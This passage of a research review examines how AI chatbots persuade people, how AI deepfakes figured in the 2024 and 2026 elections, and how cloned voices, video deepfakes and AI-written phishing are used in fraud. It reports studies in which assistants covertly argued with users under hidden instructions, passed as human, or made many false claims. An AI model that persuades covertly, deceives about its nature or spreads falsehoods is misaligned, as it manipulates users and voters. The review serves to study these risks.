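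In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) disguised their chatbot more elaborately. They told some participants that they were discussing a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and added delays to make this believable. Other participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The same chatbot reduced confidence in the theory by about 13 points out of 100 when it was presented as human and by 7 when it was presented as an AI.

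This is the best evidence that passing as human can help, but the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group, about a third of it, because they doubted that their partner was human. No one in the AI-label group could be excluded for this reason. If suspicious people are harder to persuade in general, the exclusions made the human label look more effective than it was, which is another case of the sorting problem that Montgomery and colleagues describe. A propagandist's audience would include people with such doubts, so they should count in the estimate. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, the advantage would have been about 4 points instead of 6. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would have been less than 2.

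People's views of a source can also affect how much it persuades them when they know it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this by having ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The stronger of two such warnings reduced the change in belief by 28%, and people who read it argued back more. An operator may therefore gain as much from hiding an AI's political bias as from hiding that it is an AI.

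Concealing the use of AI could also prevent a backlash. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge hypothetical contact from a political campaign. People considered contact through a chatbot less acceptable than contact with a human campaigner, more threatening to their freedom to decide for themselves, and more damaging to their trust in the organisation. They also objected more when the campaign openly meant to persuade them than when it offered information. Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so it doesn't show that AI outreach persuades less, but these objections give campaigns a reason to conceal their use of AI.

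### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the statement for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind, while a control group had no such conversation.

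The table shows how many points each change added to a model's effect. Post-training is further training, given after a model has learned from a large body of text, to shape how it responds.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
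| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift opinion most. Choosing replies this way made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist may therefore not need the largest models or permission from the companies that run them.

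The models changed opinions most when they made the most checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. Two techniques that human persuaders use, appealing to the person's moral values and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing means listening without judging and encouraging people to reflect on their own experiences.

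When the models made more claims, they also made more errors. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong.

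The errors don't seem to make the models more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use real evidence. That test was weak, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, false claims also had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

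The advantage of conversation is less certain than the table suggests. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interacting with people nor customising the message persuaded them much more than a single generic message did. The two teams agree that customising adds little. The other team's larger experiments deserve more weight on conversation, since they found a clear advantage with two different models.

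### AI against expert persuaders

If the amount of information matters so much, AI should out-persuade even skilled debaters, because people cannot type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using text chats about British policies without telling participants whether their partner was a person. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

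| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasion was not statistically significant.

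The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it no longer outperformed the coached debaters.

Participants also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. The AI that seemed more human was less persuasive, the opposite of what we would expect if AI's advantage came from realism. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasion, since longer replies differ in other ways.

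Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Unlike a clumsy deepfake, a false statistic in a chat has no visible flaw, so someone who doesn't know the subject would have to look it up.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

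### From opinions to actions

Chatbots can also get people to act, at least when the action is small and people can take it immediately. In another of their experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

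*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking with an AI makes people more likely to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

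In the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for getting signatures combined all the others, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act, and raised them by 23.7 points.

Across the versions of the chatbot in each experiment, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05 and 0.18). With only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But the correlation may be weak because changing people's minds is a different task from getting supporters to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already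 did.

### When people haven't asked for an argument

In all of these experiments, participants had agreed to a conversation and the AI could start arguing at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while they used it for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

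For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was supposed to add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when a related topic such as jobs or taxes came up. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one of those two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

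| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

(The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers are shifts toward the side the chatbot argued.)

The main obstacle was that the assistant had few chances to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached only a third of the people in the covert group, so the researchers gave everyone an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money. Even with this help, 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. The researchers had also chosen a topic that fits many everyday conversations. By comparison, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations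 and abortion in 0.04%.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on the people they reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The covert arguments were probably too slight to do more. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

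Timing also made the gap look larger. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, but people might have seen a covert argument weeks before the final survey. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, about 0.14 standard deviations would be left. It would then be four times the average covert effect instead of ten times, and about twice the effect on people the covert arguments reached.

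An assistant could argue more often or at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice. Even these brief remarks made people rate the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They also made people less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.1 standard deviations.

The results may not carry over to other issues. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Effects could be larger if a company trained its model to be persuasive instead of adding instructions, or slanted its answers on many topics at once. The participants were also unusual, because the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week and told them that they might see persuasive content. The team cancelled a planned second survey, so we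 don't know whether the effects lasted.

The experiment also has little bearing on campaigns that approach people openly. A political party or foreign government that runs its own chatbot can argue from the first message, without waiting for someone to mention the economy. For example, it can text a voter about the minister's pension policy or reply to a comment about her. But strangers can ignore it, and none of these experiments measured how many people would answer such a message and stay for nine minutes of argument.

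### How greater capability adds to persuasion

For policy opinions, more capable AI seems to get most of its persuasive advantage from supplying more argument, faster, and very little from seeming more real. In the clearest comparison, on 100-point scales, a label saying a human wrote the text added about 1 point to the effect of a written message, and possibly nothing, while letting an AI write at its own length and speed added about 4 points to the effect of a conversation. For actions such as signing a petition, it is less clear why AI succeeds, but no experiment here suggests that its success depends on passing as human.

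Realism may matter more for getting people to reply than for persuading them once they do. Someone might answer a message that seems to come from a fellow pensioner but ignore one from a campaign's chatbot, and the COVID-19 experiment suggests that the apparent pensioner might also be more convincing. Even a small increase in the number of people who reply could then matter more than a better argument.

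Most of these conversations were about policies, whereas a smear depends on a false event. The closest evidence on smears comes from Goldstein and colleagues, whose readers often accepted false or debatable claims from short articles, even though many did not find the articles trustworthy. A chatbot could add to the story about the minister and the bankers by answering a sceptical voter's questions with invented details that few people would check.

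## What happened when AI-made fakes reached voters?

Experiments show fakes directly to participants, but in an election a fake has to reach voters and compete with everything else they hear. Observers of the 2024 elections found few AI fakes that were both realistic and damaging. In the 2026 US midterms, advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-made ads, some of which showed a lifelike imitation of an opponent saying things he had never said, and the party that bought most of them lost heavily. Neither outcome shows how many votes the fakes changed. Randomised tests suggest that an ordinary political ad shifts the vote choice of people who have just watched it by one or two percentage points. If realism adds only a fraction of that, its effect would be too small to detect in election results.

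### Few realistic smears in 2024

The 2024 election was the first US presidential election since AI generators became widely available, and experts warned that deepfakes would mislead voters. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and the federal Election Assistance Commission published advice for election officials.

Most campaigns avoided AI. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and found only a handful of candidates using AI. Three of the companies said that campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out. The campaigns' own polls had shown that voters were nervous about AI.

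Some deceptive fakes appeared, such as a robocall in which a synthetic Joe Biden urged people not to vote in a primary. But a review from the Social Science Research Council concluded that many of the predicted threats did not appear in large volumes. VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 elections in Europe. The institute counted 27 viral AI-made items, 16 around the UK general election and 11 around the European Parliament and French elections.

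For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined what AI had contributed to cases collected worldwide by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. They estimated that making each of the deceptive ones without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. A propagandist without AI could therefore have produced something similar, although perhaps more slowly.

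The analysis of deepfakes from the 2024 presidential race that Tech Policy Press describes also recorded how realistic they were. The researchers sorted a sample of 70 by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject:

| | Flattering | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Only about eight of the deepfakes were realistic attacks, the kind most warnings had described. The people who made these attacks were no more likely to have used newer AI tools than traditional editing.

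All these counts are far from complete. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* notes that a few months before the vote, its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples, far below the real amount of AI-made political content. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a study which estimated that AI had generated roughly 12% of the images in posts on X about the presidential election. Both findings can be true if most AI images were memes or decoration that nobody thought worth reporting.

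The lack of visible disruption from AI-made fakes in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the effects of realism. Few people tried a realistic smear, or at least few got caught, so we can't tell what would have happened if many had tried.

### AI ads become common in 2026

Campaigns became much less cautious about using AI-generated ads within two years. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024. In May 2026 it counted 33 of them, with about $20 million in spending. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the totals at 164 ads and almost $80 million by early September.

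By October 11, 2026, political advertisers had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the ads ran in 34 states and only 27% carried a disclaimer about AI. After the election, Deck (2026) put total spending at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

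These sums are the cost of showing the ads, not of making them, and they include ads in which AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. The total spent on deepfakes of opponents must be smaller, but the published figures don't list it separately. AI ads were also a small part of campaign spending. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races in the two weeks to October 11 alone, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). That is more than three times what the AI ads had cost since the start of the cycle.

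The way the project finds AI ads also affects its results. Its staff follow news reports, search for ads with an AI disclaimer, and look for visuals that seem artificial. Searching for disclaimers will tend to overstate how often advertisers disclose their use of AI, so the true rate is probably below 27%. Looking for artificial visuals will miss the most realistic ads, which matter most here.

To avoid relying on what people notice, Gueorguieva and colleagues ran automated detectors on text and images from candidates' websites, emails and X accounts from 2023 to 2025. They started from a list of 12,977 people who had run for offices from mayor to US senator. Detectable AI content increased significantly over the period, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Campaigns often failed to disclose it.

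State laws seemed to have little effect on candidates' use of AI. Candidates in states that regulate deceptive AI content used modestly less AI in federal races, but not in state or local ones. This doesn't necessarily mean the laws failed, because nearly all of them cover only deceptive material, and a policy page drafted by a chatbot doesn't mislead voters about what the candidate has said. The study also excluded video and ended before the midterms, so it documents the growth of routine AI use, not of lifelike fakes.

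Campaigns have a reason not to label ads made with AI. In an experiment described in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), people who saw an ad without a label generally guessed that its makers had used something like video editing, and didn't think of AI unless a label mentioned it.

### The fabricated James Talarico

The clearest example of realistic AI advertising comes from the Texas Senate race between James Talarico, a Democrat, and Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general. Several groups made videos of a lifelike Talarico. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, checked the earlier ones against the record, and Rogelberg describes the later one from Paxton:

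| Advertiser | What the AI version of Talarico did | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| National Republican Senatorial Committee | Read out posts from his X account | He wrote the posts but never made the recording |
| Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit | Sang, in a dress, about "changing the gender of all your offspring" | He had said he loved the transgender children who came to the Capitol, but he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors |
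| Citizens for Sanity | Rolled out a mat for armed men at the border | He had wanted a welcome mat and "a lock on the door" |
| Paxton's campaign | Wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech on God and gender | The speech was invented |

All four used a realistic likeness, but to support very different claims. The committee's ad was closest to the genuine clips that Wittenberg and colleagues tested. Talarico had written the words in the ad, so viewers who became more confident of that were right. But the performance was fake, and tone of voice can make a sentence sound more extreme than it does in writing.

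Hardly anyone could have believed that Talarico really put on a costume from *The Sound of Music* and sang about hormones. His likeness was realistic but the event was not, so the risk was that viewers would be misled about his policies. A viewer could laugh at the scene, know that AI had made it, and still conclude that he wanted children to have surgery. A cartoon could create the same false belief. The important question for these ads is whether a lifelike face makes that belief more likely to last than a drawn one does, but experiments on deepfakes have mostly tested scenes that could have happened.

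The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), said that an ad can still affect voters emotionally when they know it is synthetic. Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiments fit that view, but the official in them was fictional, whereas Texans had months of news about Talarico. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton would have done better to use the real quotes without AI, because voters on both sides distrust it.

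In the finance minister's case, a propagandist without AI could have spliced some interviews together, but splicing could not have put Talarico in a dress on a hillside. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that falsehoods like these once needed "a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to such trouble. That probably overstates the difficulty, since Barari and colleagues needed only an impersonator and a kitchen. But AI has made such scenes cheap enough for small organisations. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that a county Republican committee in Virginia released three AI-generated ads attacking the state's governor.

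Citizens for Sanity's ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so fewer people than that saw the ads, and some of them will have lived outside Texas or not intended to vote. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and the group published its ads in June.

A fake ad can hurt a candidate even if it fools few people, because the candidate may have to spend time rebutting it. Talarico had to explain that the videos were false, and the political scientist Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, expects candidates to spend more of their campaigns doing this.

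### What the results cannot show

Talarico won. Three weeks after the election, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The report cites Republican strategists who said, after "bruising" losses up and down the ballot, that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. The strategists know campaigns well, but they also had an interest in how people explained the defeat, and the loss alone doesn't show what effect the AI-generated ads had.

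The Texas race shows why. In the two weeks to October 11, advertisers spent $96 million on it, and only 27% of that money supported the Democrat, Talarico, who still won. If his victory proved that AI ads don't work, it would also prove that conventional ads don't work, since they made up most of the spending. Other things probably mattered more, including a national mood that hurt Republicans everywhere. Without the fakes, he might have won by more, or by less if they caused a backlash.

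Comparing candidates who used AI ads with candidates who didn't would not solve the problem, because campaigns choose where to run the ads. Suppose AI ads add 1 point to a Republican's share of the vote. Without them, Republicans would lose 6 points in competitive races compared with the previous election, and 3 points in safe ones. If campaigns run AI ads only in the competitive races, the candidates who use them will lose 5 points and the rest will lose 3, so the ads will look harmful even though they helped.

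The same mistake can make fakes look powerful. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party posted a fake video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. NPR (2024) reports that Suharto's son-in-law won the presidency soon afterwards with Golkar's support, but he might well have won without the video. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad, but he was no better placed than a losing strategist to know whether the ad hurt him.

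The effect of a fake is hard to measure even when it appears just before a vote. Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake imitating a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. This was close to the feared scenario of a false event in a plausible format, with little time for a correction. Meta removed the video from Facebook, and Connolly won with 63% of the vote. With a lead of more than 30 points, she could have lost a full point to the fake without anyone being able to tell. The result shows that the fake didn't decide the election, but some voters may still have believed it.

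Some AI ads may not be meant to win votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the AI videos from the mayoral campaign of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, served mainly to spread among online influencers who already liked him. That could bring in donations and followers from across the country, few of whom can vote in a city election. If so, the vote count would not show the videos' benefit to the campaign.

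### How much an ordinary ad does

Randomised tests give a better sense of scale. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organisations hired the company Swayable to test their ads on voters before or while running them. Swayable showed an ad to some people and not to others, then asked everyone how they would vote. Researchers later obtained the results for all 617 ads, so campaigns could not leave out the ones that failed.

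| Election | Average effect on vote choice (percentage points) | Typical variation between ads (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, House, Senate and state races | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, House, Senate and state races | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

These effects are probably larger than the same ads would have on television, because participants answered right after watching the ad and heard no reply from the other side. The ads all came from one party.

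Even so, they put a rough limit on what to expect. If each of the 1.4 million impressions of the Citizens for Sanity ads had reached a different Texas voter, and the ads had worked as well as the 2018 average, they would have changed about 32,000 votes. That is about 0.4% of the roughly 8 million Texans who voted in the 2022 midterm, and the real figure for those impressions was surely much lower. The ads had additional viewers on X, and an unusually memorable ad could be more effective than average, but it would have to be many times more effective to matter in anything except a very close race.

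The researchers also used the archive to test many popular theories about what makes an ad work, including whether it helps to be negative, give new facts, arouse anger or look expensive. They found at best limited evidence for any of them, and features that seemed to help in 2018 didn't in 2020. Looking expensive isn't the same as looking genuine, but if professionals can't predict from an ad's style how well it will work, it would be surprising if a more lifelike face were a reliable advantage.

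These numbers don't measure the difference between an AI-made ad and a conventional one with the same message. The nearest academic tests are the comparison of the Warren deepfake with a real attack ad and the Utah team's comparison of deepfakes with genuine recordings. Neither found a significant difference, but the Warren deepfake and the attack ad had different content, and the Utah videos featured unknown speakers. Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* describes a commercial test of AI voiceovers in political ads. Those voiceovers only replace a narrator, so the test doesn't cover ads like Paxton's, which make an opponent appear to say things they didn't.

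A proper test would be expensive. It was common in the Swayable archive for an ad to be 50% more persuasive than average, so suppose that a lifelike fake has that much advantage over an ordinary attack ad with an effect of 1.2 points. The gap is 0.6 points. With support near 50%, the formula used earlier for false beliefs gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.006² ≈ 109,000

people for each version. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce this a good deal, because most don't change their minds. It would still be a huge survey by the standards of deepfake research.

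In a real election, the same gap would be too small for polls to detect. If one voter in five saw the ad, the lifelike version would add 0.12 points to the statewide result, while even a good opinion poll can be wrong by 3 points. But 0.12 points would still help in a race decided by a few thousand votes, which may be reason enough for campaigns to keep making these ads.

Campaigns could test whether lifelike fakes are worth using. An advertiser could make two versions of an attack ad, one with a lifelike fake and one with the opponent's real quotes on screen, randomly choose which runs in each area, and then survey voters in both. Campaigns already pay for randomised tests of their ordinary ads, and the AI versions cost little to make. But the results would usually belong to the campaign, and a party that learned its fakes worked would have little reason to publish those results. Campaigns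 might also keep quiet because voters disapprove of such fakes. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

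## When does fraud depend on a convincing imitation?

A fraudster, like the earlier caller who imitated a daughter's voice, needs to fool only one person who can make a payment, and only until the money has gone, whereas a political fake has to sway many voters before it matters.

In principle, this makes realism more valuable to a fraudster than to a propagandist. A smear can hurt a politician even among people who doubt it, but someone who doubts a caller's identity sends no money. In the notation used earlier, b is zero, so the expected loss is q × a. An imitation that raises q from 30% to 60% doubles the expected loss, whereas the same rise increased the damage from one of the invented smears by only 7%.

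But a better imitation raises q only if the victim judges by looks or sound. Someone who pays because an email seems to come from the chief executive and the deadline is an hour away may never consider a face or voice.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with what seemed to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said the fraudsters had worked from video and audio that anyone could find online. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee then sent them $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

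The employee's reactions suggest that realism mattered. He was suspicious at first and apparently not convinced by the request alone, but Dezeen reports that he felt reassured because the people on the call "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized".

Other parts of the fraud did not depend on realism. A chief financial officer has the authority to order payments, and a finance worker expects to receive such orders. The employee also made the transfers before checking with headquarters, and discovered the fraud only when he did check. Calling headquarters first, on a number he already knew, could have prevented the fraud however good the deepfakes were.

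The deepfakes may have worked without being close to perfect. Faces on a video call are small, and people are used to bad connections, so they may tolerate visible faults, as viewers did in Wegmann and colleagues' experiments. The number of apparent coworkers on the call may also have mattered more than how realistic each face looked, since a request seems safer when several people you know are going along with it.

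### A fake boss and a fake lawyer

A larger fraud hit Fideuram, a private bank owned by the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, in February 2026. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. According to Avico (2026), in *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram*, the message said that Intesa urgently needed a series of transfers to avoid losing a deal abroad, and that for practical reasons it had to make them through Fideuram.

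The fraudsters also used AI to clone a voice. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that it belonged to a well-known business lawyer, not the chief executive. About €95 million left the bank, and €36 million of it was still missing in September.

The chief executive's authority therefore seems to have come mainly from text, which anyone could have typed. The cloned voice added what looked like independent confirmation. The quality of the clone would have mattered more if the chairman knew the lawyer well. If they had rarely spoken, a confident actor might have been just as convincing.

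American prosecutors describe a similar combination in an indictment announced in November 2026. They charged three people over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million by impersonating executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). The defendants are presumed innocent. Prosecutors say the group used AI to mimic chief executives and approached thousands of companies (Brinsa, 2026, *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*). A scheme with that many targets can make a lot of money even if almost all of them recognize the fraud.

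One target, an employee at a New York investment bank, received an email in the chief executive's name that directed them to call an outside lawyer. The fake lawyer had a script that discouraged the employee from checking with colleagues. The employee authorised a payment, but Brinsa reports that the bank's back office stopped it.

The back office could stop the payment because its staff had not been exposed to the same deception. At Fideuram, a second group was also involved, but it didn't help. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers, so the instruction the department received was genuine. A fraudster who deceives someone senior enough doesn't need to impersonate anyone to that person's subordinates.

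These cases can't show how often fraud succeeds because of realism. Newspapers are more likely to cover a fraud if it involves a deepfake, and nobody knows whether the same victims would have paid without one.

### Whether people recognise a cloned voice

Experiments can at least show whether a cloned voice passes for the real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used recordings of 220 Americans and cloned each voice with a commercial service. In their first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of short clips and said whether both voices belonged to the same person. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be AI-generated, just as a fraudulent caller gives no warning.

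| Pair of clips | Judged to be the same person (median listener) |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

In the second experiment, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They therefore mistook about 39% of the clones for real voices and about a third of the real voices for clones.

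The first experiment is closer to what happens in a fraud, because a father who gets a call that seems to be from his daughter asks himself whether it sounds like her, not whether a computer made the voice. The gap between 83% and 11% roughly measures how much cloning adds to an impersonation, and it is far larger than any benefit of realism in the political experiments.

It probably overstates the advantage, though. The second speaker in the bottom row was not trying to sound like the first, whereas a fraudster would be. Listeners had also just heard the real voice. The father is frightened and has to compare a voice on the phone with his memory, so a stranger in tears might be enough to convince him.

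Familiarity with a voice could make an imitation easier or harder to detect. The listeners didn't know any of the speakers, while the father has heard his daughter for years and might notice an odd rhythm. People did catch many fabricated speeches by presidents whose voices they knew, but unlike the father, they were looking for fakes.

Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately, and they suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. Most of the clips were short, averaging about five seconds, so a real conversation would give a listener more speech to judge. However, the clones date from 2024, and newer ones may stay convincing for longer. Calling back on a known number doesn't require the listener to recognize a cloned voice.

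### What makes a phishing email work

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away passwords, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Researchers can test what makes these messages work by sending harmless versions to randomly chosen people and counting clicks. This measures real behaviour, which most deepfake experiments don't, although a click isn't a financial loss.

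Early results suggested that AI was catching up with human experts. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding et al., 2023), 30–44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19–28% for an ordinary phishing email and 69–79% for emails written with an expert method. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2024) found that fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for ordinary spam.

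With 101 people in four groups, the true difference between AI and the experts could have been nearly 30 points in either direction. The experiment also can't show why the spam got fewer clicks. The spam was less polished, but it was also less relevant to its recipients, and the expert email carried a well-known university's name.

Larger experiments have found no consistent advantage for AI writing over good human writing. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on about 9,000 employees of a university. The AI-written emails were about as effective overall as ones by communications professionals, and did better when they referred to current events. The researchers also questioned 34 people who had entered their login details. The main reasons they gave were who the sender seemed to be, how relevant the email was and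 how urgent it seemed.

One of the most effective emails in that study seemed to come from a supervisor's hacked account. When criminals control a real account, the name and address are genuine, so the imitation is perfect even with very simple technology.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on personalisation. It tested 7,741 university employees during a phishing awareness exercise. Some received a generic email written by a human or an AI. Others received one tailored to them by an AI or by a security researcher who spent seven minutes on each email.

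The published click rates are 3.7% for generic AI emails, 4.1% for generic human emails, 10.0% for AI-tailored emails and 24.2% for human-tailored emails. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the lead author's institute, concludes that AI personalisation multiplied clicks by 2.4. But the team could tailor emails only to people who had information about them online, and most of the generic emails went to people who had none. People without such information might respond differently to any email.

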